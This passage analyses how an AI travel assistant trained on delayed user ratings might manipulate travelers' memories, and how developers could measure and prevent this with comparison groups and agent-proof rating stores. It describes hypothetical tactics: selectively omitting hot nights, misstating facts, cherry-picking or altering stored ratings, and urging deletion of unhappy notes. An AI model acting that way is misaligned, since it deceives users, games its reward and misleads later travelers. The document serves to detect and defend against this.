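Suppose a hotel's air conditioning failed on three nights of a trip, and the assistant had read complaints about it before booking. The traveler also had a wonderful dinner on the terrace. On day 29, a day before the rating, the assistant sends one of these messages:

- A balanced account describes the dinner and the three hot nights, and admits that the assistant had seen the complaints.
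- A selective account shows the dinner and the beach, with accurate captions, and leaves out the hot nights.
- A comforting reinterpretation answers a traveler who feels they wasted their savings and has asked for help seeing the trip differently. It reminds them that they went walking on the hot nights and wrote at the time that they loved the empty old town.
- A false account mentions the air conditioning but claims it failed on only one night.

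| Message | Bypasses reason? | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Indifferent to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Selective | Unclear | Yes, unless the user knows why it leaves things out | Yes, if it is meant to inform the rating | Probably |
| Comforting, on request | No | No, if the user knows what the agent gains | No, if it is true and fits the facts | Depends on what else the agent would say |
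| False | Not in the strict sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The false message is the easiest to condemn, but the strict version of the bypassing account does not count it as manipulation, because the traveler reasons well from a false premise. This result weakens the case for the strict version more than it helps to justify the message.

The assistant's developer could defend the selective message by saying that every recap has to start somewhere and leave something out. Defenders of nudges make a similar argument about surgeons, who must describe an operation either by its survival rate or by its death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, the assistant has to leave something out of a recap, but it doesn't have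 to select the details that raise its own score.

Noggle's point about relevance helps explain why the same photos could be innocent a few days after the trip and misleading just before the rating. The terrace dinner belongs in a souvenir album, where the traveler would be surprised to find a photo of a broken air conditioner. But when the traveler is about to judge how well the assistant planned the trip, the hot nights are more relevant than the dessert.

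The comforting message is the most like therapy, and it is mostly defensible. The traveler asked for it, the walks really happened, and the praise for the old town is the traveler's own. But the assistant helped cause the disappointment it is comforting them about. A decent friend who had booked the same hotel would admit to being in that awkward position. If the hotel owed guests a refund for the hot nights, an assistant that cared about the traveler's reasons would mention the refund in the same message.

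On Klenk's account, even the balanced message is manipulation if the assistant sends it only because candor currently scores well, since the assistant is then as indifferent to the traveler's reasons as it would be with the selective message. It seems odd to call an accurate and complete message manipulation, and it probably isn't a problem for the traveler. But it is a warning for the developer, because the assistant would stop being candid as soon as something else scored better.

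### Whether it matters that the agent gains

A message isn't manipulative just because it raises the agent's score. Therapists charge fees and can still help clients think clearly about the past. People can also manipulate others without seeking any such gain, as when doctors secretly prolong an examination only for the sake of their patients' health.

The agent's gain is still evidence of why it sent the message. A developer could train one version of the assistant on the rating and another without it, then compare the messages they send travelers after similar trips. If only the version trained on the rating avoids mentioning hot nights, the rating is probably the reason.

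The assistant's incentive to improve the user's mood also affects consent. A traveler who asks for comfort hasn't necessarily agreed to let that comfort count as proof that the assistant did well. If they knew that a better mood would raise the assistant's reward, they might still want the message but discount its effect when rating the assistant. On Belohrad's account of hidden influence, concealing that incentive could be enough to make an otherwise honest message manipulative.

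The most serious limit on the third position concerns other users. If the traveler has honestly made peace with the hot nights and gives the trip 5 stars, they are entitled to that view, and nobody has wronged them. But the rating also rewards the assistant for booking the hotel, so training makes it slightly more likely to send the next traveler there. A therapist who helps a client come to terms with a bad holiday doesn't cause anyone else to have one. The third position therefore gives a good reason to respect how users come to see their own past, but a much weaker reason to train an agent on the ratings that result.

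### What current rules cover

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behavior, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

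The article doesn't mention memory, so it covers influence on memory only when that influence affects a later decision. An extra star on a private rating is unlikely to count as significant harm. An agent that convinced a patient a treatment had gone well, so that they skipped a vital check-up, would be a much stronger case. According to the Act's preamble, a provider need not have intended the harm, although lawyers could still argue about whether a habit that emerged in training is "purposefully" manipulative. The preamble also says the ban shouldn't affect lawful psychological treatment that meets medical standards, such as explicit consent, which leaves room for reappraisal in therapy.

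OpenAI's rules for model behavior are broader but have no legal force. One of the basic commitments in its October 2025 *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) rules out using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. The company revised the document on October 29, 2026, but left its basic commitments unchanged, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These commitments mainly concern what people may use a model for, while other rules govern the model's own conversations. The model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Under the value of human agency, it should also strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, according to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026).

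KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the memory section in the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec as guidance on how models handle stored memories, earlier conversations and context from other tools. A model's influence on what the user remembers would instead fall under the general rules on honesty and agency.

A passage Mowshowitz quotes bears directly on the third position. OpenAI wants the model to consider what users might think on reflection, such as whether they would regret sending an angry email. But the model must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. An assistant that expects a traveler to be proud later of having walked for five days in the rain would therefore still have to ask before booking the trip.

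Anthropic comes closest to addressing the selective message. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it tells the model not to create false impressions, including through technically true statements or selective emphasis, and not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or biases. In one example, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude can point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, instead of claiming that nothing could have been done. This reappraises the past without misstating what happened. The same approach would permit the comforting message about the hot nights but rule out the claim that there was only one.

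None of these company rules guarantees how an agent will behave. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" its document. A developer who wrote such a rule and then rewarded the agent for delayed ratings would be training it on two aims that can conflict, and would need a way to find out which had more influence on the agent's behavior.

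## Checking recollections against records made at the time

A developer can compare what travelers remember about a trip with contemporaneous records, which are notes, logs or ratings made during the trip. If a traveler's ratings during a trip averaged 6 out of 10 but they later remember it as a 7, the agent may not have caused the difference, because memories and standards also change without an agent's influence. To isolate the agent's influence, the developer also needs a group of travelers whom the agent leaves alone.

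Most of the methods come from research on mood, pain and daily life, in which nobody was rating an AI agent.

### Four ways to record an experience

In experience sampling, people answer short questions several times a day about how things are at that moment. In *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics*, Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020) analyzed data from 90 Americans aged 50 or older who did this on their phones six times a day for a week. The prompts arrived at random, about one to three hours apart, and participants had eight minutes to start answering. They also filled in a diary each evening and completed one day reconstruction during the week.

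In the day reconstruction method, people divide the previous day into episodes and then rate how they felt in each. According to *As cold as a fish?*, they first list the episodes in a diary that they won't have to show anyone. This stage is meant to stop them from focusing on the most memorable events.

Automatic logs don't require people to answer questions. In the Finnish study of mobile networks, Finley and colleagues used an app that measured connection speeds. The app stored failed tests on the phone and uploaded them later, so the log also covered times when there was no signal. A log of a trip could include flight delays, refunds and the temperature of a hotel room.

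| Method | What people do | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling | Answer several prompts a day | Frequent interruptions, expensive to run | Moments when people ignore the prompt |
| Evening diary | Give one summary of each day | A few minutes every evening | Changes within the day |
| Day reconstruction | List and rate yesterday's episodes | One longer session | Other days, and episodes people leave out |
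| Automatic log | Nothing | Privacy and technical work | How the events felt |

An evening diary may be enough if the developer only needs an average. Schneider and colleagues found that evening diaries and phone prompts ranked people's average feelings almost identically (correlation of at least 0.95), and that reconstructing a single day came reasonably close (at least 0.74). Both methods agreed less with phone prompts on how much people's feelings varied, particularly day reconstruction. These figures show that the methods agree about who is generally happier, which is easier than agreeing about which days of a trip were good. A single reconstructed day may also be unrepresentative of the trip, for example if it is the day of the balloon flight.

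Some diaries let people write whenever something seems worth noting. *Absolute pitch in involuntary musical imagery*, a study of tunes that play in people's heads, suggests that such diaries capture the more vivid experiences. A traveler keeping such a diary would probably mention a balloon flight and a missed ferry but not the dull afternoons between them.

Logs can have the opposite weakness of recording a lot that people don't care about. In the Finnish study, upload speed and network delay were only weakly related to how satisfied people were with their connection once the researchers accounted for download speed.

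### How far memory departs from the record

The memory-experience gap is the difference between the average of people's momentary ratings and their later overall rating. It is often small. In *How was your day?*, Neubauer, Scott and colleagues (2020) asked 242 adults in New York about their feelings five times a day for two weeks, and asked each evening how they had felt that day. On a scale from 0 to 100, people remembered their negative feelings as about 3 points stronger than they had reported during the day. The gap was 4.3 points for those aged 25 to 40 and 1.6 for those aged 53 to 65. The gap for positive feelings was not significant.

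The gap can also be in the opposite direction, and it can change over time. In *Memorable meals*, Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2021) had 103 people, nearly all students, rate how much they enjoyed each meal over eight days.

| When people rated their meals | Average enjoyment (0–100) |
|---|---|
| While eating | 80.4 |
| Looking back, right after the eight days | 75.4 |
| Looking back, four weeks later | 79.3 |

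After four weeks the average gap was no longer significant, but individual memories were still inaccurate. Fifty-one people remembered their meals as worse than they had rated them, by an average of 9.6 points, and 52 remembered them as better, by an average of 7.2. These errors almost cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that most users remember accurately.

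The form of the question also matters. *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback* points out that most studies ask people for a general impression but compare it with a calculated average. In *The "Memory-Experience Gap" for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias*, Anvari, Moeck and colleagues (2024) asked 399 people about both a whole week and its individual days. When people rated the whole week, they gave higher scores for both positive and negative feelings than the average of their daily ratings. But when they looked back on each day separately at the end of the week, their scores were lower than those they had given on the day. The usual gap may therefore come from how people summarize a longer period, not from a tendency to remember feelings as stronger than they were.

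This research doesn't give developers a standard correction to subtract from every rating. In *Recall bias affects pain and depression assessment in multimorbidity*, a pilot study of 18 older adults, the gap between recollections and records made at the time ranged from 0.03 standard deviations for negative thoughts about oneself to 0.49 for fatigue over the same two weeks. In *Forgetting Feelings*, Americans recalled, a month later, how they had felt just after the presidential elections of 2008 and 2012. They underestimated how strongly they had felt about the result but overestimated their general mood. A traveler might similarly underestimate their disappointment with a particular hotel but overestimate their general mood on the holiday.

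### When general beliefs take over

*Belief and Feeling* (Robinson and Clore, 2002) offers an explanation of why people's memories of their feelings differ from what they felt at the time. People can report a present feeling directly, but they have to reconstruct a past one. At first they can draw on memories of particular events. As those memories become harder to retrieve, people rely more on general beliefs, such as "I'm a cheerful person" or "I always enjoy the seaside".

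Robinson and Barrett (2009), in *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion*, describe experiments that timed people as they judged their emotions over different periods. Up to the last few weeks, people took longer to judge longer periods, as if they were retrieving events and combining them. Beyond that, longer periods took slightly less time, which suggests people were no longer going through individual events. Robinson and Barrett then tested 150 students in three experiments. When students judged their emotions over long periods, their quick answers matched their general self-esteem more closely than their slow ones did. Speed made no such difference when they judged their feelings "right now".

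On this evidence, a traveler who answers the day-30 question within a second may be reporting their general opinion of the assistant. Asking about particular days first might make them think about the trip itself, but the experiments were about emotions, and nobody appears to have tested this on ratings of an AI agent.

### Why a gap isn't proof of gaming

In the meal study, the students' remembered enjoyment rose by 4 points in the four weeks between the two questions, even though no assistant was involved. If an assistant had chatted with them during those weeks, a developer might have blamed the chats for the rise.

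People also revise remembered feelings to fit their current opinions. *Remembering Facts versus Feelings* describes a study of people who supported Ross Perot for US president in 1992. When Perot withdrew in July, they rated how hopeful and angry they felt. He later rejoined the race, and in November they tried to recall those feelings. People who still liked him remembered more hope and less anger than they had reported in July, while people who had turned against him remembered less hope. A traveler who has come to like an assistant for its help with other tasks might remember being calmer during a missed connection than they were.

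A gap between recollections and earlier ratings also doesn't prove that the earlier ratings were better. Neubauer and colleagues note that frequent prompts may interrupt people and lead to careless answers. They also cite a study of vacations in which people's later judgments predicted whether they wanted to repeat the trip better than their ratings during it did.

### When the user's standards change

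A traveler can remember a hotel perfectly and still rate it differently because they have since stayed in a much better one. Health researchers call this response shift. In the best-known account, published in 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz describe three forms. People may change their internal standards, as when a patient learns what severe fatigue is like. They may decide that different things matter, as when a patient comes to value family over work. Or they may redefine what they are rating, as when a patient stops thinking of health as the ability to run.

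To measure a change in standards, researchers use the then-test. After treatment, patients rate how they are now and also give a new rating of how they were before treatment, using their present standards. Then

change in standards = new rating of the past − original rating

adjusted change = present rating − new rating of the past

Suppose a patient rated their quality of life at 5 out of 10 before treatment and rates it at 5 again afterwards. They now say it was really a 7 before treatment. The original ratings suggest no change, but by the patient's present standards their quality of life has fallen by 2 points.

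A then-test works only if the patient accurately remembers how they were before treatment. If an assistant had led a traveler to forget three hot nights, the traveler would rate the hotel higher the second time, and the formula would count the forgetting as a change in standards. The test could therefore make an agent's influence on memory look like harmless growth in the user.

Survey researchers can avoid this problem with a technique called anchoring vignettes. Travelers could rate a short description of an imaginary hotel stay once during their trip and again a month later. If they rate it a point higher the second time, their standards have probably become more lenient. This comparison doesn't require them to remember their own hotel.

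### A comparison group without contact

Suppose every traveler gives ratings from 0 to 10 during a trip. When the trip ends, the developer randomly assigns half the travelers to have contact with the assistant as usual and half to have no contact with it until they have given the delayed rating. A neutral team then asks everyone the same question on day 30.

| Group | Average during the trip | Remembered score | Gap |
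|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| No contact | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The contact caused a rise of 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 points, apart from chance differences between the groups. Forgetting, changing standards and question wording affect both groups, so they cancel out.

With random assignment, the remembered scores alone would also give an estimate of 0.6 points. The ratings from the trip make that estimate more precise and let a developer see whether the contact moved memories toward the record or away from it. If the remembered scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer needs about 178 travelers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.6-point effect. Adjusting for the ratings from the trip reduces that number to about 114 if they correlate at 0.6 with the remembered scores. That correlation is plausible, since Neubauer and colleagues cite a study of older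 adults that found correlations of 0.55 to 0.63 for feelings recalled over a whole year.

The assistant's influence could partly explain even the 0.5-point gap without contact. The assistant could have undersold the trip beforehand or saved the best hotel for last, and both groups would have experienced that. The comparison isolates only what the assistant did during the interval. To test for earlier influence, the developer would also have to randomly assign people to different descriptions or plans before the trip.

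Both groups also need the same practical help after they return. If the assistant obtained a ferry refund only for travelers in the contact group, part of the 0.6 would reflect actual benefit. Human staff could handle refunds for everyone.

The developer should also keep travelers who ignore the assistant's messages in the contact group. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial of a well-being app for students, analyzed all participants in their assigned groups, however little they used the app. Leaving out travelers who ignored the messages would compare those most willing to read them with a group that includes both willing and unwilling people. If only 60% of travelers read the messages, and unread messages had no effect, an average effect of 0.6 points across the contact group would mean an average effect of one point among those who read them.

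### Distortion or a change of mind

Even a well-measured contact effect could be a legitimate reappraisal. The developer could start by asking factual questions and checking the answers against a log. Suppose the hotel's maintenance record shows that the air conditioning failed on three nights. If far more travelers in the contact group than in the comparison group remember only one, the contact has distorted their memory.

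Travelers who correctly answer questions about the three hot nights may still not think of them when choosing a score. The developer could therefore show a random half of each group their complete ratings and notes from the trip before asking for the delayed rating. Suppose that, among travelers shown the record, the contact group averages 6.6 and the other group 6.4. The contact effect falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so two-thirds of it depended on travelers not having the record in view. The remaining 0.2 is more plausibly due to reappraisal.

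This test can also mislead, because some people may lower their score just to be consistent with their earlier answers. Someone who gave the mountain walk a 2 in the rain can see that rating again and still reasonably give the trip a 9. Asking for reasons would help, since "it hardly rained" contradicts the record but "I'm proud that I finished" does not.

Contact can also correct a memory that is too negative. If travelers without contact remembered a trip as a 5.5 and those with contact remembered it as a 6.1, the effect would still be 0.6, but the contact group's average would be closer to the 6.0 they reported at the time. That would still be gaming, but it wouldn't make the average memory less accurate.

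### What studies of AI assistants have measured

Researchers have recently begun to collect both momentary and later reports from users of AI systems, which makes some of these comparisons possible. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used an AI companion for 14 days and rated their feelings before and after each short conversation. They then filled in a questionnaire about the whole experience and gave an interview. *Beyond Her* (2026) followed 102 users of role-play companions for 14 days, with three mood surveys a day. Neither study randomly varied whether the AI contacted people between an outcome and a delayed rating, and as of December 2026, no published study appears to have done so.

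A group without contact is hard to maintain. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) compared people who received an AI agent with people who used technology as they normally would. The second group could still use AI agents, so it wasn't a group without contact. In the travel experiment, the developer could switch off the assistant's messages but couldn't stop travelers from discussing the trip with another chatbot.

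In a trial of personal advice by Luettgau and colleagues, people who said they had followed the advice rated it about a point higher out of 5 than others did. Their well-being had also improved more since before the conversation, but the difference was only 0.11 on a combined score. The two scales aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't prove that people gave the advice too much credit, but it shows why a developer would want to measure well-being before the conversation as well as collect ratings afterwards. Luettgau and colleagues also warn that people may misremember whether they followed the advice, which a log could check for some kinds of advice.

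Long follow-ups lose many people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, and 439 (37%) replied to a second survey about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for people who didn't return, but such corrections depend on assumptions about who is missing. In the travel experiment, regular messages might keep more people in the contact group, so the developer would have to compare dropout between the groups.

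### What momentary ratings get wrong

Participants in the study by Neubauer and colleagues answered 83% of prompts, a high rate partly because the researchers invited only people who had answered more than 80% during a two-day trial. Ordinary travelers would probably skip more, and they may skip prompts at the worst moments. Suppose a traveler receives 70 prompts, answers 58 with an average rating of 7, and ignores 12 while stressed, when they would have given a 4. The true average is about 6.5, so a traveler who remembered the trip accurately would seem to underrate it by half a point. But skipped prompts shouldn't bias the comparison between the contact groups, because travelers are assigned to groups after the trip.

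These records can also have gaps for safety reasons. Schneider and colleagues told participants not to respond while driving, so a driver's record of a road trip would leave out much of the trip.

Prompts can also change the experience. Someone who has to rate a sunset may enjoy it less, or notice for the first time that they are bored. *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* warns that repeated self-ratings may cause response shift. A developer could check for this by giving some travelers no prompts and comparing their delayed ratings with everyone else's.

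A detailed log of a trip can show where someone slept, what they spent and who was with them, including companions who never agreed to take part. A developer can check a missed connection using the flight times, without a record of everywhere the traveler went.

If a developer rewarded the agent for momentary ratings instead of delayed ones, the agent would learn to raise those. It could suggest an ice cream shortly before it expects users to be asked for a rating, or steer travelers away from a hard walk that they would later be glad to have done. Momentary ratings are more useful as a check on a sample of users than as a reward. Even then, a developer who keeps discarding versions that do badly on the check will gradually select for agents that do well on it, whether or not they help users more.

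### Who should keep the record

An assistant that stores the ratings could change them, and people often accept altered versions of their own answers. It could also mislead users by showing them only some of their unaltered ratings. If a trip's 14 daily scores average 6, but the assistant shows the traveler only the five best days, which average 8, the trip will seem better than the traveler rated it at the time. A traveler who trusts the record may be easier to mislead this way than one who relies on memory alone.

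The ratings should therefore go straight from the traveler to a store that the agent can't write to, through an app that it can't operate. This matters more when an agent has access to the user's phone or email, because it might otherwise read the prompts, answer them or learn when they arrive. Random timing helps only if the agent can't see the schedule.

The store should keep original entries and add corrections as new ones. It should record when each entry was made, since a rating filled in on the flight home isn't a momentary one. The app in the meal study marked meals entered late. Many field studies omit such information, and Li and colleagues point out that studies of patient experience typically don't report how long after a visit patients gave their ratings.

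Someone other than the agent also has to decide what the traveler sees before giving a delayed rating. The simplest fair rule is to show the traveler's answers from every day in order, including days with no answer, or to show none. Facts about the agent's work should come from the airline or hotel where possible, because an agent that writes its own booking log could leave out a warning it ignored.

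Travelers should be able to see and delete their records. Deletions leave gaps, and an agent could encourage them by suggesting that a traveler delete some unhappy notes. The store could count deleted entries without keeping their contents, so that the developer could see whether travelers in contact with the agent deleted more than other travelers.
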